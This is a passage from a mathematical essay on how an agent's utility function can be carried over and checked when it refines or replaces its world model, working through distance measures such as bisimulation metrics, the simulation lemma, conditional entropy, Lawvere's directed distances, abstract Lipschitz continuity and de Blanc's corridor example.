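$K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where moving probability from $u$ to $v$ counts as the amount moved times $d(u,v)$. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

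Suppose a cured patient in the clinic yields a utility of 1 every month, everyone else yields 0, and $g = 0.9$. The distance between a cured patient and one whose operation failed is 1 in the first round and $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ in the second, and it approaches 10 over further rounds. The two kinds of ill patient differ only by 0.01 in their probability of being cured, so the distance between them approaches $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 0.09$. Their values, or expected total discounted utilities, are 8.1 and 8.19. The distance here equals the difference in value, and Ferns and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than that difference.

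Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this metric to states in two different models and prove a triangle inequality across three models. They also give a tighter bound on the error caused by merging states. If the clinic merges the two kinds of patient and uses 91% for both, it overvalues the first kind by 0.09. An older bound, calculated from distances inside the detailed model, allows an error of $2 \times 0.09/(1-0.9) = 1.8$. Tao and colleagues halve this to 0.9, and their distance between the detailed and merged models gives exactly 0.09, the actual error. They also tested using one model's best plan in another, on randomly generated models with 20 states. Their bound on the loss always held, while an earlier measure that had not been proven to bound the loss sometimes fell below it.

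### How much value a small error can cost

A simpler bound needs only the size of the error in the transition probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or equivalently the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Let $e$ be the largest total variation between what the coarse model predicts for a block and what the fine model predicts for any state in it, counting only moves between blocks. Suppose every fine state keeps the utility of its coarse state, and take any plan that chooses actions by coarse state. Write $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the plan's values in the two models, and $P_1(c' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ into the block of $c'$. Then

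$$\begin{aligned} V_1(s) - V_0(q(s)) = {} & g\sum_{c'} \big[P_1(c' \mid s,a) - P_0(c' \mid q(s),a)\big]\, V_0(c') \\ & + g\sum_{t} P_1(t \mid s,a)\,\big[V_1(t) - V_0(q(t))\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first sum is the effect of misplacing probability in the next step. At worst, a share $e$ goes to the best coarse state instead of the worst, so this sum is at most $eS$, where $S$ is the spread between the highest and lowest values in $V_0$. The second sum is an average of errors from later steps. If $\Delta$ is the largest error for any state, the two sums together give $\Delta \le geS + g\Delta$, and therefore

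$$\Delta \le \frac{g\,e\,S}{1-g}.$$

With utilities between 0 and 1 per step and $g = 0.9$, no value exceeds 10, so $S$ is at most 10. An error of $e = 0.01$ then changes a plan's value by at most $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 10/0.1 = 0.9$. A model that fails the transition test by 0.01 everywhere therefore still predicts every plan's value to within 9% of the maximum possible value.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the version for two models with the same states the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the damage because it lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ at every step. After 100 steps with $e = 0.01$, that adds up to all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two models' predictions instead. At least a share $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-e)^t$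 remains after $t$ steps. When the models agree on utilities, this gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1}{1-g(1-e)},$$

which is about 0.83 for the same numbers. The improvement is larger for bad models. At $e = 0.2$, the older formula allows an error of 18 on a scale that ends at 10, while the new one allows 6.4.

Lobel and Parr show that this bound can't be improved without further assumptions by giving a case that reaches it. Their case compares a model in which a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever with one in which that state moves to a zero-value state with probability $e$ at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to look for better ways of training models instead of tighter analysis.

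An agent usually wants to know how much it will lose by acting on the wrong model. The model may overestimate the value of the plan it ranks highest by up to $\Delta$ and underestimate the value of the best plan by up to $\Delta$, so the loss is at most $2\Delta$, or about 1.65 here. For a coarse model, "the best plan" means the best plan that chooses actions based only on the coarse state. A doctor who can tell mild from severe cases may do better than that plan.

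### The discount does much of the work

These bounds depend heavily on the discount $g$. If $g = 0.999$, meaning the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, a leaking state with $e = 0.01$ can produce an error of 909 out of a possible 1,000.

Without a discount, even the distance between states can jump when a probability changes slightly. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, compare a process that shows heads forever with one that tosses a coin until it lands on tails. If tails has probability zero, the processes behave identically and their distance is 0. If tails has any positive probability, it will come up eventually and the distance is 1. So the most common undiscounted metric can be fragile in the same way as exact matching, even though it should have fixed that problem.

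In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this happens. The distance between two states is the probability that they eventually show different labels when run side by side, with their random moves paired so that they behave alike as often as possible. It is continuous exactly when, under some such pairing, the two runs with probability 1 either show different labels or reach the same state. The coin processes fail this condition because they can run in parallel forever without meeting. In another example, a state lies 0.05 from each of two others. After a tiny change in the probabilities, one distance grows slightly and the other jumps to 1. Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the pairs where the distance is discontinuous, so a checker can look for them before trusting a small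 undiscounted distance.

### Errors over a long chain of models

Suppose an agent replaces its model 100 times, and its utility function changes by at most 0.01 each time under a given metric. By the triangle inequality, the last function is within 1 of the first.

The order test sets no such limit. Suppose the agent refines its model ten times, and each time it splits its best state in two, keeps the old utility for one part and doubles it for the other. Every step passes the test, because both parts still rank above everything that the old best state ranked above. But the highest utility grows 1,024-fold, from 10 to 10,240. If "under observation" is still worth 5 and "ill" 2, the agent will give up observation for a gamble that has a 1 in 3,400 chance of the new best state and otherwise ends in illness.

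The average test prevents this if it holds exactly at every step. If it holds only in expectation, as in London and Mohseni's reflection principle, utilities can drift. Suppose a utility moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability at each of 100 independent steps. The standard deviation of the total change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, so the utility typically ends about 1 from where it started. It ends at least 2 away about 6% of the time. The largest possible change is 10, but the chance of that is negligible. A metric that allows a change of 0.1 per step has the same worst case, but it also lets the agent move in the same direction every time, which makes 10 easy to reach.

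A distance therefore controls drift only if someone sets a limit for the whole chain of changes. They can measure each new function against the first one, or shrink the distance allowed for each successive change. If the first change may use 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on, halving each time, the total stays below 1 however many changes follow.

This arithmetic also requires a measure under which errors combine predictably. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that any measure of how well one model simplifies another should have this property. People often can't compare a new model with the truth, or even with the most detailed model available, so they compare it with its predecessor. If errors don't combine predictably, people can learn little about the final model from a series of good comparisons.

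Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners. One simplification removes the second unit's effect on the temperature, and the next removes the first unit's effect as well. They calculate the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. When both units are set to 100, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error from the full model to the simplest is 1.52. The full model gives a 39% probability to a temperature above the lowest value, and the simplest gives it about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

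Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick one of two models, then draws an outcome from that model. The distance between the models is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin toss. The two steps now have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole change has an error of 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42. They prove that the error of the whole change never exceeds the sum of the errors of its steps.

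Their proof uses the triangle inequality and also requires that feeding two predictions into the same further step does not increase the distance between them. This requirement fails if the step stretches the scale, for example by sending outcomes that are 1 apart to outcomes that are 2 apart. An agent that doubles its utilities stretches the scale in this way, so an earlier error measured in utility doubles too.

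The measure must also compare predictions about the effects of interventions. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with known correct explanations and deliberately broken ones. The only measures that reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones compared the effects of interventions and also tested whether the variables left out had no effect. An agent intervenes in the world when it acts, so a distance based only on passive observation could miss the errors that matter to it.

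### A small distance can hide a disaster

Suppose two models of the clinic differ only in the probability of an oxygen supply failure that would kill many patients. One model gives it probability 0 and the other 0.001, and the staff value it at −1,000,000. The total variation between the models is only 0.001 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.02, but their expected utilities differ by 1,000. If the models instead differed only in the colour of the waiting-room chairs, and assigned probability 1 to different colours, both distances would be 1, the maximum, even though the staff don't care about the colour.

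The value-loss bound gives the right answer here because it multiplies the error by the spread of values, which is now about a million. But the bound requires that spread as an input. The metric of Ferns and colleagues contains the term $|U(s) - U(t)|$, and the version for two models subtracts a utility in one from a utility in the other. An agent in an ontological crisis doesn't yet have utilities for its new states, so it can't use this distance to decide what they should be.

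Rischel and Weichwald raise a related objection to error measures that depend on a metric on outcomes. Choosing such a metric means deciding how much the high-level variables matter before anyone has assessed whether they are the right variables. It also requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and someone with that knowledge could simply check which actions the model recommends. Rischel and Weichwald consider it an advantage that their own measure doesn't need such a metric, but without one it can't distinguish errors about important variables, such as the oxygen supply, from errors about unimportant ones, such as the chairs.

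One reply is to guard against every utility function in some class instead of choosing one. Total variation already does this, because it equals the largest difference in expected utility between the two models for any function with values between 0 and 1. The worst such function gives 1 to the outcomes that are more probable under the first model and 0 to the rest. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) likewise states the simulation lemma for any function with values in this range, and uses the average error over the states that a plan visits. The checker then needs to know only how much utility could be at stake, not the utility of each new state.

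This does avoid the circularity, but it can require a lot of data. If the stakes may reach a million and the expected utility must be right to within 1, the probabilities must be right to within one in a million. To be 95% confident that an operation causes a disaster less often than that, the clinic would need about three million operations without a disaster. If the stakes have no limit, no positive error in the probabilities is small enough. A narrower class of utility functions requires less data. The Kantorovich distance, for example, considers only functions that give similar utilities to similar states, but someone must then say which states are similar.

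One could also measure the change with the old utilities, copied to the new states. This needs no new judgements, but it can't detect that a new distinction matters. If the old model put working and failing oxygen supplies in the same block, both get the same utility, so an error about which will occur adds nothing to the measured change.

The bounds that the staff declared before the split work better. If "well" is worth between 8 and 12, "under observation" 5, and "ill" between −4 and 4, every new state is worth between −4 and 12. An error of 0.01 in total variation changes the expected utility of the next state by at most $0.01 \times 16 = 0.16$, whatever numbers the staff later choose within those bounds. The refinement map gives each new state the bounds of its old block, and for this purpose it only has to match the states correctly. The probabilities can fail the sum and transition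 tests, and the distance measures by how much. However, a state that belongs to no old block has no declared bounds, so the staff must at least say how bad it could be before they can take reassurance from a small distance.

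## Whether the distance has to be a full metric

Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance are both full metrics. Judging whether an agent's goal survived a change of model doesn't require all four properties of a metric. Two of them, symmetry and the rule that only identical things are at distance zero, hinder the judgment.

Suppose a clinic has four equally common kinds of patient:

1. in pain, north ward
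2. in pain, south ward
3. comfortable, north ward
4. comfortable, south ward

The full model keeps all four apart. The pain-only model, 12|34, merges the two wards, and the ward-only model, 13|24, merges patients in pain with comfortable ones. An empty model puts everyone in a single state.

Conditional entropy measures how much detail one model has that another lacks. It does so in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. For models $M$ and $N$ with states $m$ and $n$,

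$$H(M \mid N) = -\sum_{m,n} P(m,n)\,\log_2 P(m \mid n).$$

This is the average amount that someone who knows the state in $N$ would still have to learn to know the state in $M$. It can serve as the distance from $M$ to $N$ because it measures the detail an agent loses by replacing $M$ with $N$. If a patient is "in pain" in the pain-only model, the patient is equally likely to be of kind 1 or kind 2, so the distance from the full model to the pain-only model is 1 bit. The distance back is 0, because anyone who knows which of the four kinds a patient belongs to also knows whether the patient is in pain.

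| From | To full | To pain-only | To ward-only | To empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pain-only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ward-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance from $M$ to $N$ is zero exactly when the state in $N$ determines the state in $M$, ignoring states with probability zero. These models contain no actions, so no transition test is needed, and $N$ is then a refinement of $M$. The zeros in the table therefore reproduce the refinement order. The pain-only and ward-only models are incomparable, and the distance between them is 1 bit in each direction.

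### Why symmetry is a disadvantage

Lawvere (1973), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, worked with distances that need not be symmetric. In a commentary added in 2002, he notes that one can make such a distance symmetric by adding the distances in the two directions or by taking the larger. He advises leaving this until the end of a calculation, because the asymmetry carries a lot of information.

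In the clinic example, combining the two directed distances into one loses information. Taking the larger one puts the full and pain-only models 1 bit apart, and the pain-only and ward-only models also 1 bit apart, even though the first pair is a pure refinement and the second exchanges one fact for another. Adding them separates those two cases but still gives the same score to gaining a detail and losing it.

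The direction of the change matters a lot for values. Suppose the staff value a comfortable patient at 10 and a patient in pain at 0. An agent moving from the pain-only model to the full one can copy both numbers, but an agent moving from the full model to the ward-only one has to average them. Both wards then get a utility of 5, so the agent no longer has a reason to relieve pain. Either symmetric distance gives 1 bit for both changes.

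Even with a direction, bits measure detail and not importance. Moving from the full model to the pain-only one also loses 1 bit, but it loses nothing the staff care about. If a model merges normal operation with an oxygen failure that has probability 0.001, the loss is only about 0.011 bits. (The statistician Lucien Le Cam's deficiency is a directed measure that counts the harm to decisions instead.)

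A directed distance can also apply to values themselves, through the bounds that the staff declare. This distance, the excess, is the farthest that any point of the new interval lies outside the old one. If "well" had bounds of 8 to 12 and "well on drugs" gets 6 to 10, the excess is 2. If it gets 9 to 11, the excess is 0, although the reverse change, from 9 to 11 to 8 to 12, would have an excess of 1. Zero excess means that the new bounds lie inside the old ones, as monotonicity along refinements requires, and a positive excess is the size of the violation.

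The larger of the two excesses between two intervals is their Hausdorff distance, a standard metric on sets. Lawvere uses it as an example of a distance that people usually discuss only in symmetric form, although the one-way version gives approximate inclusion.

### Different models at distance zero

A metric can be zero only between identical things. An agent that renames its states has a formally different model, but it has neither gained nor lost anything, so the distance should be zero. Refinement is an even clearer case. Conditional entropy is useful because it gives zero from a coarse model to any finer one.

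Program analysts dropped this requirement for similar reasons. In *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations*, Campion, Urban and colleagues give the example of two different lists of inequalities that describe the same region of space. An analyst may want the distance between the lists to be zero because they have the same meaning. An analyst may also care about only two of a program's variables and want to ignore differences in the rest.

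The weaker rule that the distance from a thing to itself is zero still applies. If the distance between two models is zero in both directions, a checker can count them as equivalent but must still keep the map between them, as with the ball under the cups.

### What the other two axioms protect

The triangle inequality is the one to keep, because it limits the total change over a chain of models. Conditional entropy satisfies it:

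$$H(M \mid K) \le H(M \mid N) + H(N \mid K).$$

Someone who knows the state in $K$ can first find out the state in $N$ and then use it to find the state in $M$. This always works, so finding the state in $M$ directly from $K$ can't require more information than going through $N$.

Squared differences don't satisfy the triangle inequality. If a checker scores each change in a utility by its square, twenty changes of 0.5 score 0.25 each and add up to 5, while the whole change of 10 scores 100. An agent that keeps replacing its model produces a chain of changes like this to bound. Campion and colleagues had no such chain in their framework for measuring incompleteness, so they could do without the triangle inequality, because they compare an analyser's result directly with what the program does.

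Requiring distances to be non-negative stops gains in detail from cancelling losses. Suppose a checker measures distance as the old model's amount of detail minus the new model's. This measure obeys the triangle inequality and gives zero from a model to itself. Going from the pain-only model to the full one scores −1, and going from there to the ward-only model scores +1. The total is 0, although the agent has forgotten which patients are in pain.

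Value preservation therefore needs a directed distance that may be zero between different models.

### An order is a distance with two values

The match between zeros and refinement extends beyond entropy. During a lecture in 1967, Lawvere noticed that the triangle inequality resembles the rule for composing arrows in a category, and he later found that the mathematician Felix Hausdorff had compared metric spaces with partially ordered sets. Orders and distances both assign a value to every ordered pair of elements, and the values obey parallel rules.

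| | Order | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | true, false | 0 to ∞ |
| Best value | true | 0 |
| Worst value | false | ∞ |
| A thing and itself | $x \le x$ | $d(x,x) = 0$ |
| Chains | if $x \le y$ and $y \le z$, then $x \le z$ | $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$ |

If a distance takes only the values 0 and ∞, the triangle inequality is equivalent to transitivity. If the distances from A to B and from B to C are both 0, the distance from A to C must also be 0, and if either is ∞, the inequality imposes no limit. Lawvere interprets distance as the cost of turning one thing into another, so 0, or "true", means "already achieved" and ∞, or "false", means "unattainably expensive".

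*The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) lists three ways in which Lawvere's spaces are more general than ordinary metric spaces. Distances may be infinite, different points may be at distance zero, and, "most significantly", distances need not be symmetric. *Canonical Extensions of Quantale-Enriched Categories* (2026) defines, in general, the order that underlies such a structure. For distances, the definition puts $x$ below $y$ when the distance from $x$ to $y$ is zero. This order need not be antisymmetric, so equivalent models have to count as one, as they did in the refinement order.

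Any order can be turned into a distance in this way without losing information. Converting a distance into an order turns every non-zero number into "false", whether it was 0.01 or 1,000. Lawvere also describes a looser order, in which $x$ is below $y$ whenever the distance from $x$ to $y$ is finite.

A checker can use that looser order as a veto. It first copies the old utilities to the fine states, so that both utility functions apply to the same states. The distance from $U$ to $V$ is infinite if $V$ loses even one strict ranking in $U$, and otherwise it is the largest change in any state's utility. The clinic's copied utilities were 10, 10, 5, 2 and 2. A change to 12, 8, 5, 4 and −4 keeps every strict ranking and has a distance of 6, because severe illness falls from 2 to −4. A change to 17, 3, 5, 4 and −4 has an infinite distance, because a well patient on drugs now ranks below one under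 observation. Going back from 12, 8, 5, 4 and −4 to the copied utilities also has an infinite distance, because the agent would no longer prefer mild illness to severe illness.

This distance obeys the triangle inequality. If every step keeps the rankings, so does the whole chain, and the largest change overall is at most the sum of the largest changes at each step. Limiting that sum therefore enforces the order test and also prevents the unlimited doubling that the order test alone allows. The checker still has to choose the limit and fix the scale of the utilities.

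### From a closure operator to a distance and back

In *Relating Distances and Abstractions*, Campion and colleagues asked whether distances and simplifications are different tools or whether one can be derived from the other. They represent a simplification as a closure operator $\rho$ and use pre-metrics, which are distances that need only be non-negative and zero from a thing to itself.

A closure operator defines a pre-metric in which two descriptions are at distance 0 if they have the same closure and ∞ if they don't. In the clinic's five-state model, "mildly ill" and "severely ill" both have the closure "mildly or severely ill", so they are at distance 0, while "severely ill" and "under observation" are at distance ∞. The pre-metric still determines the closure operator, because the closure of a description is the largest description at distance 0 from it.

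Going the other way takes much more work. A pre-metric can give zero from $x$ to $y$ but not from $y$ to $x$, and its zeros need not form consistent groups. The paper's procedure forces it into shape in six steps:

1. Wherever the distance is 0 in one direction, set it to 0 in the other.
2. Wherever $x$ is at 0 from $y$ and $y$ at 0 from $z$, set the distance from $x$ to $z$ to 0, and repeat until nothing changes.
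3. Set all other distances to ∞, so that the descriptions fall into separate groups.
4. Map each description to the smallest one that covers its whole group.
5. Enlarge the results where necessary, so that a more precise input never gives a less precise output.
6. Apply the map repeatedly until it has no further effect.

The effect can be large. In the paper's example, the descriptions are the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4}, and only four pairs of different sets start at distance zero: {1} and {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}, {2} and {1, 2}, and {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The resulting closure operator maps every description to one of four sets: the empty set, {4}, {1, 2, 3} or the whole set. It maps {1} and {2} to the same set, although they didn't start at distance zero. The group containing {1} and {3} sends {1} to {1, 3}, and the group containing {1, 3}, {2} and {1, 2} sends both {1, 3} and {2} to {1,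 2, 3}. Two other pairs start at distance 2 and end up infinitely far apart.

A designer who simplifies a model by rounding small differences in cure rates to zero should expect the same kind of spread along any series of rates in which each differs only slightly from the next.

Campion and colleagues also point out that an order alone does not supply distances, so someone has to define them explicitly. The staff can know that the five-state model refines the three-state one and still not know how large a change in utility is acceptable.

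### Simplifying first and measuring afterwards

The same paper combines the two tools by measuring distances between simplified descriptions:

$$d^\rho(x,y) = d(\rho(x), \rho(y)).$$

As an example of a directed distance, let the distance from one set of states to another be the number of states the second adds, or ∞ if the second doesn't contain the first. The distance from "under observation" to "under observation or severely ill" is 1. Simplification raises it to 2, because the coarse model can't include severe illness without mild illness. The distance from "mildly ill" to "severely ill" falls from ∞ to 0.

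In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion and colleagues work out which metric axioms the combined distance satisfies. It is symmetric if $d$ is, and it obeys the triangle inequality if $d$ does. Unless $\rho$ changes nothing, it gives zero between some pair of different descriptions, whichever $d$ is used. A checker who compares descriptions through a coarse model therefore cannot require different descriptions to be a nonzero distance apart.

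A distance that measures the imprecision of an analysis should also be compatible with the order. Campion and colleagues require that whenever $x \le y \le z$, neither the distance from $x$ to $y$ nor the distance from $y$ to $z$ exceeds the distance from $x$ to $z$. A more precise analysis then never gets a worse score than a less precise one. For nested bounds on a utility, the difference in their widths meets this requirement.

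Utilities need not move further from their original values with each refinement. If the value of "well on drugs" goes from 10 to 19 at one refinement and back to 10 at the next, its distance from the original is first 9 and then 0. Comparing only the first and last utility functions would miss whatever the agent did while the value was 19.

With such a distance, an analyst can relax completeness, the condition under which simplifying first makes no difference to the answer. A step $f$ is partially complete with error $\varepsilon$ if

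$$d\big(\rho(f(S)),\ \rho(f(\rho(S)))\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } S.$$

The paper's example is a loop that subtracts 2 from a whole number while the number is above 1. If the starting set is {2, 4}, the loop always ends at 0. An analyser that keeps only intervals has to start from the interval 2 to 4, which includes 3, and from 3 the loop ends at 1. The analyser reports the interval from 0 to 1, one value too many. The error never exceeds one value, whatever the starting set, so the loop is partially complete with an error of 1.

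This is a tolerant version of the test for sets of states, much as a bound on total variation is for the transition test. But the error is a count of values, so it doesn't reflect their consequences. If the program goes on to divide by $x - 1$, the one extra value is enough to cause a false alarm.

One argument about partial completeness uses symmetry. If simplifying an input changes the result by at most $\varepsilon$, then two inputs with the same simplification have results at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The proof bounds the distance from the first result to the result both inputs share after simplification, then the distance from that shared result to the second, so it needs the $\varepsilon$ bound in both directions.

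The clinic example shows why. The coarse model gives ill patients a 0.5 probability of a cure, while the probability is 0.6 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones. If the distance counts only drops, it is 0.1 from mild cases to the coarse figure and 0 from severe cases to the coarse figure, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But the distance from mild to severe cases is 0.4, which is more than $2\varepsilon$. A checker can repair the argument by also measuring the drop from the coarse figure to severe cases, which is 0.3.

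### Limiting the rate of change

Lipschitz continuity, a stricter form of continuity, requires the output to change by at most $k$ times as much as the input. The abstract version introduced by Campion and colleagues in 2026 applies this to simplified descriptions. If $\eta$ simplifies inputs and $\rho$ simplifies outputs, it requires

$$d_{\text{out}}\big(\rho(f(x)),\rho(f(y))\big) \le k\, d_{\text{in}}\big(\eta(x),\eta(y)\big) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

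One of their examples is a malware detector that counts how often the letter "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. An observer sees only which band of ten the count falls in, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input distance is the number of single-byte edits between files, ignoring the order of the bytes, which doesn't affect the count. One edit can raise the count from 9 to 10, which moves the top of the band from 9 to 19, so $k$ is 10.

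For any $k$, inputs at distance zero must give outputs at distance zero. The loop that subtracts 2 therefore fails for every $k$ if the distance compares interval sizes, because the sets {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} have the same interval but the intervals of their results differ in size by one.

Suppose $f$ gives each fine state its utility, and the input distance compares only coarse states. Mild and severe illness are then at distance zero, so they must have equal utilities, however large $k$ is. Within a block, this requirement is as strict as the exact test. A designer who wants the agent to be able to care about new distinctions has to add a fixed allowance $\varepsilon$ or measure input distances in the fine model.

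Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one step follows another. The abstract ones do so only if the steps fit together. Suppose the first step controls its output as seen through $\rho$, and the second needs its input controlled as seen through $\eta$. Then there must be a number $t$ such that

$$d(\eta(x),\eta(y)) \le t\, d(\rho(x),\rho(y)) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

and the constant for both steps together is $k_1 t k_2$. If the first step controls only the length of a file and the second is the malware detector, no finite $t$ exists, because "aaaa" and "bbbb" have the same length but very different counts.

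When both steps use the same simplification, $t$ is 1. Twenty steps with $k = 1.1$ then have a combined constant of about 6.7. If $t$ were 2 at each of the 19 joins, the constant would be 524,288 times larger. If the chain can be any length, the bound stays finite only if $kt$ is at most 1.

Branching and repetition need further conditions. If a program may take either of two branches, the proof requires a limit on how much merging their results can increase the distance. If it may repeat a step, the proof requires either a known maximum number of repetitions or a distance that makes no sudden jump as the set of possible results grows. In one example, a step changes positive numbers to negative ones and discards everything else, so a second repetition has nothing to work on. With that limit on repetitions, the rules give a constant of 2, whereas the rule for unlimited repetition gives infinity.

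### What it would take to apply this to world models

These results are about programs, and they compare properties within one shared domain, such as all sets of whole numbers. The definition of abstract Lipschitz continuity allows inputs and outputs to have different domains, but the rules for composing steps assume a single domain. An agent that replaces its world model changes the domain.

For a pure refinement, the fine model can serve as the shared domain, because every set of coarse states corresponds to a set of whole blocks of fine states. If neither model refines the other, someone has to construct a common refinement first. Conditional entropy has the same limitation, since it requires the joint probability of a state in one model and a state in the other.

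The distance also has to stay the same when states split. Counting the extra states fails because adding "ill" to a description adds one state in the three-state model and two in the five-state model. Adding up the probability of the extra states works better, because "ill" has probability 0.2 in both models and the sum test guarantees that the probability stays the same under any exact refinement.

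The hardest requirement is that $f$ assign a utility function to every model the agent might adopt, including models nobody has thought of. A program meets the corresponding requirement because it gives a definite result for every input, so an analyst can compare the results for any two inputs. If the staff supply a utility function only after seeing each new model, they can check past changes, but a Lipschitz constant for future changes would be a guess.

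### Armstrong's length of a relation

Armstrong offers a distance that doesn't need a shared domain. It measures how far the probabilities of the old and new models, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, are from agreeing along the relation $r$ between their states. The length of $r$ is

$$L(r) = \min_{Q_0',\,Q_1'} \Big( \sum_{w} |Q_0(w) - Q_0'(w)| + \sum_{v} |Q_1(v) - Q_1'(v)| \Big),$$

where $w$ runs over the old states and $v$ over the new ones, and the minimum covers all pairs of distributions that make $r$ Q-preserving. It is the smallest total correction that would make the two models consistent.

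Suppose the clinic splits "ill" and also finds that 0.25 of its patients are ill, not 0.2, and 0.55 are well, not 0.6. Moving 0.05 of the new probability from the ill states to the well ones restores agreement with the old model. This changes two blocks by 0.05 each, so the length is 0.1.

Armstrong proves that $L(r) = 0$ exactly when $r$ is Q-preserving, so an exact split has length zero. He also proves a triangle inequality. If $r$ leads from the oldest model to the middle one and $p$ from the middle one to the newest, the combined relation $pr$ satisfies

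$$L(pr) \le L(r) + L(p).$$

If the clinic's next change has a length of 0.04, the two changes together have a length of at most 0.14. The proof requires both relations to be Q-birelational, so it doesn't cover a change that adds a possibility such as "lost" or rules one out.

The length suits the case that motivated Armstrong, the move from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. The two theories nearly agree at low energies, but physicists made the move because Newtonian mechanics was wrong elsewhere, so no exact relation between them could preserve the probabilities. A small length means the old model needed little correction.

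But $L$ is symmetric. Reversing a relation doesn't change its length, so $L$ can't distinguish gaining detail from losing it. Merging all of an agent's states into one has length zero, because the probabilities still add up to 1. A checker who uses $L$ to measure corrections also needs a directed measure, such as conditional entropy, to detect lost detail.

It also measures predictions rather than values, because utilities don't appear in the definition. Both maps for the ball under the cups have length zero, even though they give the agent opposite goals.

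## When neither model refines the other

De Blanc tested his algorithm on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into the wall at either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that cell has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

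The five-cell model has more states than the four-cell model but doesn't refine it. A refinement map would have to send the new left end to the old left end, because the agent sees a left end only in those two cells. In the old model, three moves to the right take the agent from there to the right end. The transition test would therefore require the map to send the new fourth cell to the old right end. But an agent in the new fourth cell sees neither end, so the map fails the observation test. The four-cell model can't refine the five-cell one either, since four states are too few to cover five, so the two models are incomparable.

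The two corridor models also have no common refinement. Suppose a third model refined both. Any of its states that belonged to the new model's left end would also belong to the old model's left end, because of what the agent sees there. After three moves to the right from such a state, the agent would be certain to see the right end according to the old model, and certain not to see it according to the new one. The two models therefore contradict each other, so at most one is right. A model that sorts patients by age and one that sorts them by diagnosis are also incomparable, but both can be right, which makes them much easier to deal with.

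### De Blanc's search for an approximate map

Since no exact map exists, de Blanc looks for the best approximate ones. He uses the map $\phi$ from the new model to the old and a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from the old model to the new. Despite the notation, $\phi^{-1}$ need not be a true inverse of $\phi$. Both maps are stochastic, meaning that they send each state of one model to a probability distribution over states of the other.

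The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. Write $T^x$ for a model's transition probabilities under action $x$ and $A$ for its observation probabilities. The algorithm looks for the maps that minimise

$$\begin{aligned} &\sum_x \Big[ D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) \Big] \\ &\quad + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big), \end{aligned}$$

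where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

De Blanc's program started with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even though a better one may exist. The table shows the best map from ten runs. Its last column adds a second goal, in which the four old cells had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.

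| New cell | Old cell | Utility, original goal | Utility, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| left end | left end | 0 | 0 |
| second | second | 0 | 1 |
| middle | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| fourth | third | 0 | 2 |
| right end | right end | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought it should. The difference between 0.503 and 0.496 means nothing, because the corridor is symmetric and the mirror image of this solution scores equally well.

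The maps are rougher than the utilities suggest. In the new model, a move to the right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. The simulation through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36, the right end 0.50 and the middle cell 0.14. Translating an inner cell of the old model to the new model and back returns the same cell with a probability of about 0.85, which fits De Blanc's observation that the round trip almost recovers a state. For the new model's middle cell, the probability is only 0.28. The goal survives because the agent uses $\phi$ only to carry over its utilities and plans with the five-cell model.

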